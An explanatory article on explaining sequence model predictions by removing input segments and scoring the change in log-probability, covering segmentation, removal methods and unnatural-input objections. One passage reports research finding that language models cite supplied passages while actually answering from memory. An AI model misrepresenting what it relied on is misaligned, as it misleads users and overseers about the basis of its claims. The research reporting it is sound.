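# Explaining a sequence model's prediction by removing segments of its input

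## What it means to explain a prediction by removing part of the input

A sequence model takes an ordered series of items, such as the words of a text or the readings of a heart monitor, and computes a prediction from it. The most familiar kind is the language model, which predicts the next piece of a text. A large language model contains billions of learned numbers, and people generally can't tell directly from them why the model made a particular prediction. An analyst can instead remove a phrase or sentence from the input, run the model again, and record how much its score for the original prediction changes. Repeating this for each part of the input lets the analyst rank the parts by their effect on the prediction, and this ranking serves as the explanation.

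Removing part of the input addresses only why a model made a prediction, not how the network's internal mechanism produced it. Shickel and Rashidi (2020) draw this distinction in *Sequential Interpretability*, where methods address the "why" question by pointing back to elements of the input.

### Tokens, forward passes and the target output

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the model over a sequence of tokens, called a forward pass, gives a probability at every position for each token that could come next. To write a response, the model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Scoring an existing response takes only one forward pass. The analyst places the response after the input, runs the model, and looks up the probability of each response token given everything before it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues,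 2024) defines the probability of the whole response as the product of these probabilities.

Products of many probabilities get very small, so analysts work with logarithms (natural ones here). The log-probability of an event that is certain is 0, and less likely events have more negative values. Logarithms also turn the product into a sum. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.36, and their log-probabilities of −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69 add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) states that the change in a sentence's log-probability likewise equals the sum of the changes for its tokens. An analyst can therefore see which words of a response a removal affected.

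The target output is the response or prediction being explained, and it stays fixed while the input changes. The analyst can then compare the model's score for that output before and after each removal. If the model wrote a new response after every removal, the analyst would have to compare texts, which can differ in wording but agree in substance.

For a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the target output is the label. For a long response, it is often a single sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute the probability of that sentence given the input and the part of the response that precedes it. The earlier part of the response therefore remains available to the model, and it may already state the fact whose source the analyst is trying to find.

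### The leave-one-out score

The analyst first divides the input into segments. A segment is a contiguous part of the input that comes out as one unit: a phrase, a sentence, a premise, an event, a paragraph. Leave-one-out means removing each segment in turn from the otherwise complete input. Each removal gives a score:

score(i) = log p(output | full input) − log p(output | input without segment i)

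This is the removal score of segment i, also called the log-probability drop when written in this form. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) use the same formula in *AttriBoT* and note that scoring every segment takes one forward pass over the full input and one more for each segment, which requires a lot of compute for long inputs and large models.

Since the score is a difference of logarithms, it corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. A score of 0.69 means the removal halved the probability of the target output, and a score of 2.3 means it cut the probability to a tenth. A positive score means the segment raised the probability of the target output, and a score of zero means removing the segment made no difference to it.

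An invented story of five sentences shows the arithmetic. Neither the story nor the probabilities come from a real model.

1. Mara left her keys in the car.
2. It was raining.
3. Her brother borrowed the car.
4. She got home at six.
5. The front door was locked.

The target output is "Mara could not get in", and the model gives it a probability of 0.80 when the input contains all five sentences. Filling in the table takes six forward passes.

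| Sentence removed | Probability of the target output | Removal score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keys in the car | 0.32 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 2. Raining | 0.79 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 3. Brother borrowed the car | 0.62 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4. Home at six | 0.80 | 0 | 5 |
| 5. Door locked | 0.40 | 0.69 | 2 |

For sentence 1, the calculation is log 0.80 − log 0.32 = −0.22 + 1.14 = 0.92. The sentences rank 1, 5, 3, 2, 4, though the order of the last two means very little because a gap of 0.01 is too small to rely on. When counting how many parts of an input matter to a statement, Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a part relevant if excluding it changes the probability by a factor of at least two. By that standard, sentences 1 and 5 are relevant and the mention of the brother is not.

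The table contains five numbers about one model and no reasons for them. A reader may infer that the brother scores 0.25 because keys left in a car are a problem mainly when the car is gone. That is probably right as a reading of the story, but the table doesn't show that it is the reason for the score.

Each score also depends on the other four sentences being present. If the story had mentioned the keys twice, removing either mention alone might have changed nothing. This is called redundancy, and it needs separate treatment. Leave-k-out removes k segments together and records the joint change. The scores measure necessity, meaning whether the model needs a segment to make its prediction. Testing whether sentence 1 is sufficient, meaning that the model would reach the same conclusion from it alone, requires a different experiment.

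A score is negative when a sentence makes the target output less likely. Suppose the story had a sixth sentence, "Mara kept a spare key under the mat", which lowered the model's probability for the target output from 0.80 to 0.50. Removing that sentence restores the probability to 0.80, so its score is log 0.50 − log 0.80, or −0.47.

Researchers disagree about what to do with negative scores. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) averages the change in log-probability over the response's tokens and then discards the sign, on the grounds that a change in either direction shows that the response depended on the word. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) instead sets negative scores to zero before comparing segments. Discarding the sign is reasonable for finding whatever the model is sensitive to, but it seems a poor choice for explaining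 a conclusion, since the spare key would then rank among the reasons for a conclusion it is evidence against. Setting negative scores to zero avoids that problem but hides the counter-evidence.

### Where the method comes from

Researchers in computer vision ran the same experiment on photographs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier located the object in a picture or guessed from the surroundings. They used a procedure called occlusion, sliding a grey square across the image and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply, and the classifier's top label became "tennis ball", for a ball that was still visible. *Grad-CAM* (2016) also uses the sign of the change. It treats a region as evidence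 for a class if covering it lowers the class score, and suggests that the region may contain other, confusing classes if covering it raises the score.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to language by erasing units inside the network, single dimensions of word vectors, and whole words of the input. Segment removal developed directly from the last of these. In film reviews, erasing words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" harmed the classifiers' decisions most.

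The negative scores helped find errors. In one review labeled negative, "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", erasing "revelatory" improved the model's prediction. The classifier had evidently treated the word as a sign of a positive review, although it praises only one performance in a film the review otherwise calls flat.

Their score differs slightly from the one defined above. It tracks the *correct* label, whereas a removal score tracks the label the model predicted, and the two labels differ whenever the model is wrong. It is also a relative change, divided by the starting value. To rank words, they average each word's score over all the test examples that contain it, so a high rank for "masterpiece" describes how the classifier generally treats the word. The printed formula makes a harmful erasure negative, while the paper's tables count harm as positive,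 so anyone who reuses the formula should check its sign.

Leave-one-out remains in use. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a well-studied setting and presents it as following Li and colleagues' work on erasure. The paper also distinguishes it from the best-known alternative, the Shapley value, which averages a part's contribution over many subsets of the other parts. Leave-one-out makes a single deletion from the full input, so its score is easier to state and check but describes only the model's behaviour near the original input.

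### Other experiments called ablation

Many papers call the removal of input segments "ablation", but the word has at least two other uses that readers can confuse with this one.

In the most common of these experiments, the researcher removes part of the network and leaves the input whole. In the same paper as the grey square, Zeiler and Fergus deleted layers from their classifier, trained each reduced version from scratch, and compared error rates. Removing the two large fully connected layers raised the network's top-five error on validation images from 18.1% to 22.4%, and removing two middle layers as well raised it to 50.1%. Other researchers keep the trained network and erase a pattern of activity inside it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the example of erasing the concept "dog", which would succeed if the model then captioned pictures of dogs wrongly but otherwise behaved as before.

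The other use does involve the input, but it measures an average over a body of text. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) shuffled or deleted words in the more distant context of Wikipedia text and measured how much usable information was lost. Keeping only the nouns in that context lost less than 15% of this information. We can infer almost nothing from this average about any one prediction, which may well depend on a verb.

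O'Connor and Andreas also trained a new model for each kind of ablation, because a model that has never seen text with parts missing may do badly because the input looks strange rather than because it lacks information. Someone explaining a prediction can't retrain the model, since the explanation has to be about the model that made the prediction. The analyst therefore has to deal with the problem of strange inputs when choosing how to remove a segment.

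### Causing an output and supporting it

A removal score measures how much the model's output changes when a segment is removed. People often want an explanation to instead identify the passage that shows the output is true. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named these two kinds of source in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative source supports a statement, as a good citation does, while a contributive source helped cause the model to produce it. The same sources would corroborate a sentence whichever model produced it, but whether a source is contributive depends on the model.

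Worledge and colleagues defined contribution only for training data, by comparing a model with one trained without the source in question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended the term to the input, which is the sense that matters for segment removal. They distinguish contribution from support with the example of a model that misreads a fact and writes something false. A search for support may find nothing, because no passage supports the false statement, but a contributive method should find the passage that the model misread. Mara's story would show the same difference, and reveal a flaw in the model, if removing "It was raining" had cut the probability to 0.40. The rain would then have contributed as much as the locked door, though rain is no reason for being locked out.

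A model's own citations are therefore weak evidence of what it relied on. *OmniTrace* (2026) presents an attribution method for models that handle text, audio and video, and compares the parts of the input that a model cited with an equal number chosen by the method. For the model Qwen2.5-Omni, hiding the parts chosen by the method did 3.1 times as much damage as hiding the cited parts on audio, and 1.7 times as much on documents. On video the damage was equal, and for another model, hiding the cited parts of videos did more damage. The value of citations as evidence thus varies with the model and the type of input.

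Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this more directly on six open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. They found a value, typically a date, that appeared both in a model's answer and in the passages supplied to it, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model now gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory, meaning what it learned in training. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. The rate also depended on the size of the change. For one model, it was 4.6% when the false date was a few years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the claims from memory still cited passages, although those passages now gave a different value.

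This result also limits what leave-one-out can show. Abbas and colleagues used it to detect answers the model gave from memory, and it scored only 0.541 to 0.667 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A likely reason is that a passage can make an answer more probable even when the model would have given that answer without it. Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed word with all of the passages and with none did better, at 0.79 on average, but Abbas and colleagues consider even that too inaccurate to act on.

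The comparison takes little extra computation. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) scores each fixed answer with the full context, with an empty context, and with each chunk removed in turn. For Mara, the empty context would add a seventh forward pass, with none of the five sentences before the target output.

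## Choosing the segments to remove

Mara's story was already divided into sentences with one fact each. Most inputs aren't, so the analyst has to decide where to divide them before scoring anything. This choice affects the ranking because a removal score applies to a whole segment and doesn't show which of its words were responsible.

### From tokens to paragraphs

Removing single tokens gives the most precise location, and the analyst doesn't have to choose any boundaries. But a token may be only part of a word, so removing it can leave a misspelling when the analyst meant to remove an idea. Removing whole words also causes problems. *LIME-LLM* (2026), which introduces a method for explaining text classifiers, argues that masking single tokens often destroys a text's structure in tasks where meaning depends on several words together, such as detecting toxic language.

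Phrases keep such words together. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "made it worth it", whose meaning is spread over four words. But the text doesn't mark where a phrase begins or ends, so either a person or a parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence) has to choose the boundaries.

Sentences are easy to find from punctuation, and removing one usually leaves grammatical text. But they vary a lot in how much they contain. If Mara's story had included "It was raining and the front door was locked", that sentence would have scored about the same as the locked door alone, and a reader couldn't have told that the rain contributed almost nothing.

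A premise is a single claim that an argument relies on, and an event is a single happening in a story. One sentence can state two premises, and one event can take three sentences to describe. People usually want to know which claim or event mattered, so these units suit their question, but two analysts may well divide the same text differently.

Removing whole paragraphs requires the fewest removals but gives the least precise answer. Removing a large unit can also leave the model with a different task. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a word problem about people working on a puzzle, divided into three components. With the full prompt, the model answered 1 in all five samples. Removing the requirement to convert units changed all five answers, and removing an instruction to report a smaller number changed none. Removing the size of the puzzle and the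 workers' speeds changed only one, although the problem contains no arithmetic without them. According to the paper, the model fell back on a small, generic number of hours, usually 1. These answers matched the original by coincidence, and anyone who judged only by how many answers changed would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the data.

The best size can vary within a single text. Boyle and colleagues built a tool that lets people set the segments by hand and demonstrated it on a prompt asking GPT-4o mini whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the customer doesn't want raw meat. The model correctly answered no. With sentences as segments, the two sentences containing these facts ranked highest, but they also mentioned the chef's first trip to France and the customer's love of steak. Separating out phrases such as "signature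 and only dish" showed that the decisive details themselves scored high. The tool's fidelity score, which reflects how quickly the prediction changes as the tool removes the top-ranked segments, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

This is one example, chosen to demonstrate the tool. In a small study, Boyle and colleagues asked four people with machine-learning experience which explanation was most helpful: one based on hand-made segments or ones from two automatic methods. They preferred the hand-made segments in 64% of comparisons. This is better evidence of what readers find helpful than of how the model makes its predictions.

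### Words that change each other's meaning

Scores for single words are hardest to interpret when one word reverses or strengthens another. Suppose a classifier assigns the label "negative" a probability of 0.90 (again an invented number) for the sentence "The film is not very interesting".

| Words removed | Text that remains | Probability of "negative" | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | The film is very interesting | 0.05 | 2.89 |
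| very | The film is not interesting | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| interesting | The film is not very | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| not very interesting | The film is | 0.50 | 0.59 |

"Interesting" is a word of praise, but it gets a score of 0.25 as evidence for a negative review. The score is calculated correctly, since the classifier rates the sentence as less negative without the word. But a reader could conclude that the classifier treats "interesting" as a criticism wherever it occurs. The score can't rule this out, and it would be a serious fault.

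The three words' scores add up to 3.11, more than five times the phrase's score of 0.59. Removing "not" turns the criticism into praise, while removing the whole phrase leaves no opinion. To measure how much the prediction depended on this criticism being in the review, the analyst needs the phrase's score.

### Counting the candidates

An analyst who doesn't know in advance which phrases matter could try every contiguous span. A text of n tokens has n spans of length one, n − 1 of length two, and so on down to a single span that covers everything:

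n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2

This comes to 210 spans for 20 tokens and 80,200 for 400 tokens, and each span needs its own forward pass. Many spans would also cut across phrases, as "film is not" does, so the results would be hard to interpret even if the forward passes took no time.

Analysts therefore usually fix a partition, which divides the whole text into segments that don't overlap. If the 400 tokens form 20 sentences, leave-one-out requires 20 removals. Analysts can instead build a hierarchy by joining neighbouring segments into larger ones until a single segment covers the text. Joining two at a time gives a total of 2n − 1 segments for n tokens, or 799 for 400 tokens. Scoring paragraphs first and splitting only the highest-scoring one can reduce computation, but Boyle and colleagues point out that this can miss important text in the others.

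Partitioning the input keeps the number of possible removals low only if the analyst removes one segment at a time. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) divides prompts into about 15 to 24 sentences and applies LIME, a method that removes random combinations of segments and fits a linear model to the results. There are 32,768 combinations of 15 sentences and about 16.8 million of 24, so the paper samples at most 1,000.

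### Sampling and Occlusion

A hierarchy can show how much two phrases contribute by being joined. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) measure this as the score of the joined phrase minus the scores of its two parts on their own. The leave-one-out score of "interesting" doesn't work here, because it was measured with "not" present. Jin and colleagues therefore require context independence, meaning that a phrase should get the same score whatever words surround it.

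Their method, Sampling and Occlusion, approximates this by varying the words near the phrase:

1. Choose a phrase, such as "interesting", and blank out the words next to it. A setting called N determines how many.
2. Use a language model to fill the blanks with words that fit the phrase and the rest of the sentence. One filling might read "a truly interesting story".
3. Run the classifier on the new sentence, replace the phrase with padding (filler tokens that carry no content), and run the classifier again. Record the difference between the two scores.
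4. Repeat this for K different fillings and average the differences.

As a formula, with s standing for the classifier's raw score for a label before conversion to a probability:

importance(phrase) = (1/K) × Σ [s(filling k with the phrase) − s(filling k with padding)]

Jin and colleagues used 10 neighbouring words and 20 fillings, so each phrase takes 40 runs of the classifier, plus the work of producing the fillings.

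Sampling the neighbours corrects the score for "interesting". Few of the sampled neighbours are likely to negate the word, so removing it usually makes the sentence less positive, and the word gets a positive score. The phrase "not very interesting" includes the negation, which stays in place whichever neighbours are sampled. The hierarchy can then show a positive word inside a negative phrase, with the sign changing where "not" joins.

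Jin and colleagues tested the method on an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, and on BERT, a pretrained language model that they trained further for each task. Both were standard kinds of classifier at the time. One of their datasets consists of film reviews in which people had rated the sentiment of every phrase. On BERT, the scores from replacing a phrase with padding had a correlation of 0.41 with these ratings, and Sampling and Occlusion raised it to 0.66. For single words, they compared BERT's scores with the weights of a word-counting classifier, and the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.63. The gains on the LSTM were smaller, from 0.49 to 0.56 for phrases and from 0.65 to 0.72 for words.

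Jin and colleagues also tried taking the neighbouring words from real training sentences. This worked well for single words but reached only 0.47 for phrases on BERT, because a long phrase rarely occurs twice in a collection of texts. Leaving the neighbours blank did much worse than sampling them. Including more neighbours helped at first and then made little difference, which they attribute to words seldom interacting with distant ones. That seems a reasonable assumption for the sentiment of a short review, but it is a poor one for an argument, where a conclusion may depend on two premises a page apart.

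Agreement with human ratings shows that the scores are sensible readings of English, but it is weaker evidence about the classifier, which may respond to a phrase differently from a person. Jin and colleagues accept that the score describes the classifier's general behaviour, as Li and colleagues' averages over test examples do. An analyst explaining one prediction therefore still needs the removal score of the phrase in its actual sentence.

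### Regions and phrase searches

Some models make several predictions about the same input. A named-entity tagger, for example, marks each name in a sentence as a person, a place or something else. *EXSEQREG* (Güngör, Güngör and Uskudarli, 2020) calls the token positions that belong to one such prediction a "region". In its Turkish example about the Ali Sami Yen Stadium, the name covers positions 2 to 5, which form the region for the label "location".

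EXSEQREG removes one grammatical feature at a time, such as the marking of a case ending, from all the tokens in a region, rather than removing the region itself. It then records how the probability of each label changes and fits a linear regression to the changes, which gives every feature an importance value. For Finnish, Güngör and colleagues compared the important features with the hand-written rules of an existing tagger. All seven features that the method selected for locations also appeared in the rules, although it missed five others. For times, only one of the eight features it selected appeared in the rules. Regions are also useful for segment removal because they specify exactly which output to explain. An analyst could keep the stadium's label as the target and remove phrases elsewhere in the sentence.

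*Exclusion and Inclusion* (Maji, Bali and colleagues, 2020) searches for the phrases to remove instead of fixing them beforehand. Starting from each word in turn, the algorithm removes that word, then that word and the next, and so on. It scores each removal by the percentage change in the model's output. A full search of an n-word text covers all n(n + 1)/2 spans, so for long texts the algorithm stops extending a phrase once another word no longer increases the effect. Maji and colleagues report that phrases are generally at most ten words long, even in texts of 5,000 words.

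If the search stops early, it can miss the phrase that matters. In the invented review, removing "not" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.05. Removing "not very" leaves "The film is interesting", for which the classifier might lower that probability only to 0.10. Because this drop is smaller, the search stops and returns only "not". It's unclear how often this happens, because Maji and colleagues tested the algorithm only on LSTMs and present highlighted examples without an overall measure of accuracy.

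### When removing a word changes nothing

Results from larger models seemed to be another reason to avoid removing single words. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) removed words one at a time from 100 film reviews and asked ChatGPT to classify what remained. When the prompt told the model to explain before predicting, 82.6% of the words had a removal score of exactly zero, compared with 54.5% when the model predicted first. The reviews averaged 18 words, so with the first prompt about 15 words in a typical review tied at zero and could not be ranked.

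One review described a movie as "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever". Removing "ever" left the model's prediction at 0.90. Removing "greatest" as well lowered it to 0.80, where it remained even when only "One of the, movies" was left. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model can infer missing words and treats the gaps as typing errors, which it overlooks as people would because it was trained to respond as they do.

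Part of the effect may come from rounding. ChatGPT didn't give access to token probabilities, so Huang and colleagues used the confidence that the model wrote in its answer, which was usually a round number. If the model's confidence moved from 0.88 to 0.91 and it wrote 0.9 both times, the score would be zero. Rounding matters less when testing whether the label flips. Removing the top-ranked word flipped it in 18% of reviews with the first prompt and 14% with the second, compared with about 25% in earlier work on RoBERTa, a smaller model from 2019. These rates suggest that the model is less sensitive to removing a word, but the real insensitivity is much smaller than the 82.6% implies.

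If a model can reconstruct a missing word from the rest of the phrase, removing the whole phrase also removes the words it would use to do so. The prediction is then likely to change more, and fewer segments will tie for the size of the change they cause.

The 2026 paper *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* confirms the finding only in part. It tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, whose probabilities could be read directly. In one response, removing an "and" 17 words before the word "complete" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely next word. The "and" had no bearing on the question.

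Removing a word from the prompt could also change the probability of a complete response. The paper reports how many prompt words, when removed, changed the response's average log-probability per token by at least 0.1. Over a response of 100 tokens, a change of 0.1 per token adds up to 10, which is a factor of about 22,000 in the probability of the response. For the smallest model on a set of school mathematics problems, 293 prompt words met this threshold, and five met a threshold of 0.5.

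Correct answers were more robust, except to the loss of a few particular words. The paper suppressed one prompt word at a time by zeroing the model's stored representation of it, which isn't quite the same as deleting the word. On the mathematics problems, suppressing a randomly chosen candidate word changed accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points in the two models tested. Suppressing the most influential word lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 44.2% in one model and from 86.5% to 67.9% in the other, most likely because that word was often a number in the problem.

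An analyst who can read log-probabilities should therefore expect few exact zeros. The stronger argument for larger segments is that word-level rankings can fill up with words that don't explain the prediction. Three of the paper's authors checked 150 words whose removal had changed the next word even though the model, when asked, had answered that it would not. They considered 87% of these words superfluous to the reasoning. A sentence's score also includes the effect of any "and" in it, but it includes the effect of the sentence's content too, and a reader can at least ask whether that content is a reason for the prediction.

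### Rules for dividing a text

It's best to cut at boundaries of meaning, keeping a negation with what it negates, a number with its unit, and a condition with its consequence. It's also best to settle the boundaries before looking at any scores, because moving them afterwards can favour the answer the analyst expected. Making finer cuts after a first ranking, as in the restaurant example, is a good way to follow up a result, but the analyst should say that those cuts were chosen after seeing the ranking.

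Scores are easier to compare when the segments are similar in length, or when each segment's token count is listed next to its score, because a long segment may rank high simply because it contains more. Dividing the score by the length is a poor remedy, since it penalises a long sentence with one decisive word. Boyle and colleagues had the same problem when comparing partitions, so they plot the change in the prediction against the percentage of words removed. Plotting it against the percentage of segments removed would favour partitions with large segments.

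Rerunning the analysis with a second partition, such as clauses instead of sentences, helps show whether the ranking depends on where the input is cut. If the top-ranked segments contain mostly the same words in both runs, the ranking doesn't depend much on the cuts. If a sentence ranks first but none of its clauses scores highly, the clauses may be redundant with one another. The second run is especially useful for a model's own written reasoning, where the steps often have no obvious boundaries.

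## Removing a segment and measuring the change

### Removing the whole context first

Before ranking segments, the analyst should score the target output with both the full context and an empty one to check that the prediction depends on the context. If the log-probability barely changes, the model could have produced the output without the context, and a ranking of segments may be mostly noise.

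Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, ran this check on every token of the summaries that a model called BART wrote for news articles. They compared the full model's next-token probabilities with those of two models that saw only the summary so far. One was the same summarization model without the article, and the other was the language model it had been trained from. The distance between two sets of probabilities could range from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap).

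For 17.6% of the tokens in one dataset, both models without the article came within 0.5 of the full model, and for 69.6%, neither did. The first group was largely function words and completions such as "Nations" after "United". It can include names too, since the model supplied "Khan" after "Sadiq" with or without the article. The check is worth doing token by token because a sentence may depend on the article for only one of its words.

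Xu and Durrett also gave the model only parts of the article, which tests whether those parts are sufficient for a prediction rather than necessary. In a summary about a cyclist winning the UCI Mountain Bike World Cup, the model assigned the target word a probability of at most 0.16 when given any single sentence of the article, but 0.71 when given two of the sentences together.

A near-zero result in the whole-context check doesn't prove that the model ignored the context. With the context, the model may reach the same output in a different way, as Xu and Durrett acknowledge. The result can also be near zero because the effects of different segments cancel out. If one sentence doubles the output's probability and another halves it, removing both changes nothing, so it is still worth removing a few segments one at a time.

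The instruction has to stay in place, or the drop will partly show that the model no longer knows its task. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the whole prompt and leave only the slot for the text empty. They then use the empty prompt's score as a zero point:

share retained = (score with part of the text − score with no text) / (score with full text − score with no text)

In one example, a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and 0.50 for no text, a difference of 0.28. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the probability is 0.72, so those two words retain 0.22 of that difference, or 79%.

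### Ways to remove a segment

| Operation | Grammar and pronouns | Position of later text | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | Usually grammatical for whole sentences, but pronouns can lose their referents | Moves forward | What would the model predict from the shorter text? |
| Mask the tokens | A visible gap remains, and pronouns can lose their referents | Unchanged | What would it predict if it knew that something was there, but not what? |
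| Block attention | The text is intact, but the model can't use the segment | Unchanged | What would it predict without access to these tokens? |
| Insert neutral filler | Intact if the filler fits | Unchanged if the lengths match | What does the segment add compared with something irrelevant? |
| Resample | Usually intact | Roughly unchanged | What does the segment add compared with what would probably be there? |

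Deletion is the simplest way to remove a segment and needs no access to the model's internals, but its side effects are easy to overlook. Deleting the first sentence of Mara's story leaves "her" in "Her brother borrowed the car" with no one to refer to. It also removes the only mention of Mara's name, which the target output repeats, so part of the sentence's score of 0.92 could be due to the name rather than the keys.

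Masking replaces each token in the segment with a symbol that stands for a missing word. It suits models trained to fill in such gaps. BART was trained this way, so Xu and Durrett masked single words in its input. They deleted whole sentences instead of masking them, since the remaining text is still grammatical. Basu and Chakraborty don't mask input to models trained only to predict the next token, because masking makes those models produce degenerate outputs.

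A model uses attention to draw on other tokens while processing one. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the chosen tokens because deleting them would shift the positions of later tokens and require retokenizing the text. Blocking requires access to the model's internals. The analyst also has to block attention to the segment from later input tokens, not only from the response, or those tokens will pass its content on.

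Replacing a segment with filler can preserve features of the text that deletion would disrupt. "Mara left her coat in the hall" keeps the name, the pronoun's referent and the approximate length, so the score compares the model's prediction when the keys are in the car with its prediction when a coat is in the hall. No filler is entirely neutral, since even the coat might have a spare key in its pocket, so averaging over several fillers is safer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on how the tokens are removed, so scores are comparable only if the analyst removed tokens the same way for all of them.

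Deletion is a particularly poor choice in genomics. Models that predict DNA activity commonly read a window of fixed length, and the distance between two sites can matter, so deleting ten letters would cause problems by shifting everything after them. The software package tangermeme instead shuffles the letters within a region and leaves the rest of the sequence unchanged. It does this 20 times by default, and its *Tutorial B2* averages the results. One option, the dinucleotide shuffle, also preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs.

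The tutorial shuffles five regions of an artificial sequence, one at a time. Shuffling the three regions with inserted protein-binding sites lowered the model's raw score by 0.61, 0.28 and 0.16. Shuffling the other two, which the tutorial describes as mostly artifacts of how it located the regions, raised the score by 0.05 and 0.15. An analyst who ignored the signs of these changes would have ranked the weakest real site and the larger artifact almost equally.

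### The unnatural-input objection

The strange inputs that led O'Connor and Andreas to train new models can also distort removal scores. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered the probability to 0.890, although the comma has no bearing on whether the review is positive.

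A model's prediction can also stay the same when removing words has left an input that no longer makes sense. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They tested this on questions about a paragraph, questions about a photograph, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. On average, only 1.5 to 2.3 words remained. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", while the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People who answered the shortened questions about paragraphs scored 31.7 out of 100, compared with 80.6 for those who saw the full questions.

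Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since the models weren't trained to be unsure about nonsense. A segment can therefore get a low removal score even when a person couldn't answer without it. For example, one paragraph said where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised. Removing "Broncos" from a question about it left the model's confidence near 0.9, even though the question no longer specified a team. Feng and colleagues don't regard this as a fault of leave-one-out; the low score for "Broncos" correctly reflects a flaw in the model.

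I think that reply works for single removals. It's weaker when the flaw appears only after several words have been removed, and Feng and colleagues note that leave-one-out would miss those cases. They also trained the models further to be uncertain about the shortened inputs. After this training, the average length of a shortened question about a paragraph rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

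In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant value. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained from scratch on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was evidently still there, and the original classifier failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

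Hooker and colleagues' method, Remove and Retrain, deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from every image in a dataset, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. This evaluates a ranking method rather than an individual prediction, and they acknowledge that retraining changes the model. They add that when the same information appears in several places, accuracy may not fall until all of it is removed.

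Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject part of Hooker and colleagues' reasoning. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing part of the input is unambiguously what changed the prediction. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to an input unlike any in that data depends heavily on things such as its random starting weights. Suppose a classifier was trained to predict the sentiment of single words and never saw a mask symbol. Masking any word then gives the same input, a lone mask, and the score for that input reflects nothing the classifier learned about sentiment.

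Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words on BERT and RoBERTa, two models that had learned to fill in masked text. With each method, they removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens and measured accuracy. Masking tokens and blocking attention to them reduced accuracy the least. Deleting tokens gave accuracy up to 4.7 percentage points lower than blocking attention, and setting their internal representations to zero gave accuracy up to 10.5 points lower than masking. Averaging over generated replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

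One remedy, called Counterfactual Training, is to include inputs with missing tokens in the training data. This improved accuracy on such inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods, while accuracy on intact inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average. It also made explanations look less impressive. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the words selected by a random search lowered a standard model's confidence by 55.8 points but the retrained model's by only 31.6. Much of the larger drop seems to come from the inputs being unlike those the standard model was trained on.

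This remedy helps a developer who can plan for explanations before training. It's less useful to someone auditing a finished model, who needs to know how that model behaves. Basu and Chakraborty make the same point against another method that fine-tunes the model on altered inputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) instead rescales the model's outputs without changing its weights.

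### Replacing words with likely alternatives

Kim and colleagues' own answer was to stop leaving gaps. Their method, input marginalization, has BERT suggest words for the position and averages the classifier's prediction over them, weighting each word by its likelihood:

p(label | word i removed) = Σ p(w | rest of the text) × p(label | text with w in place of word i)

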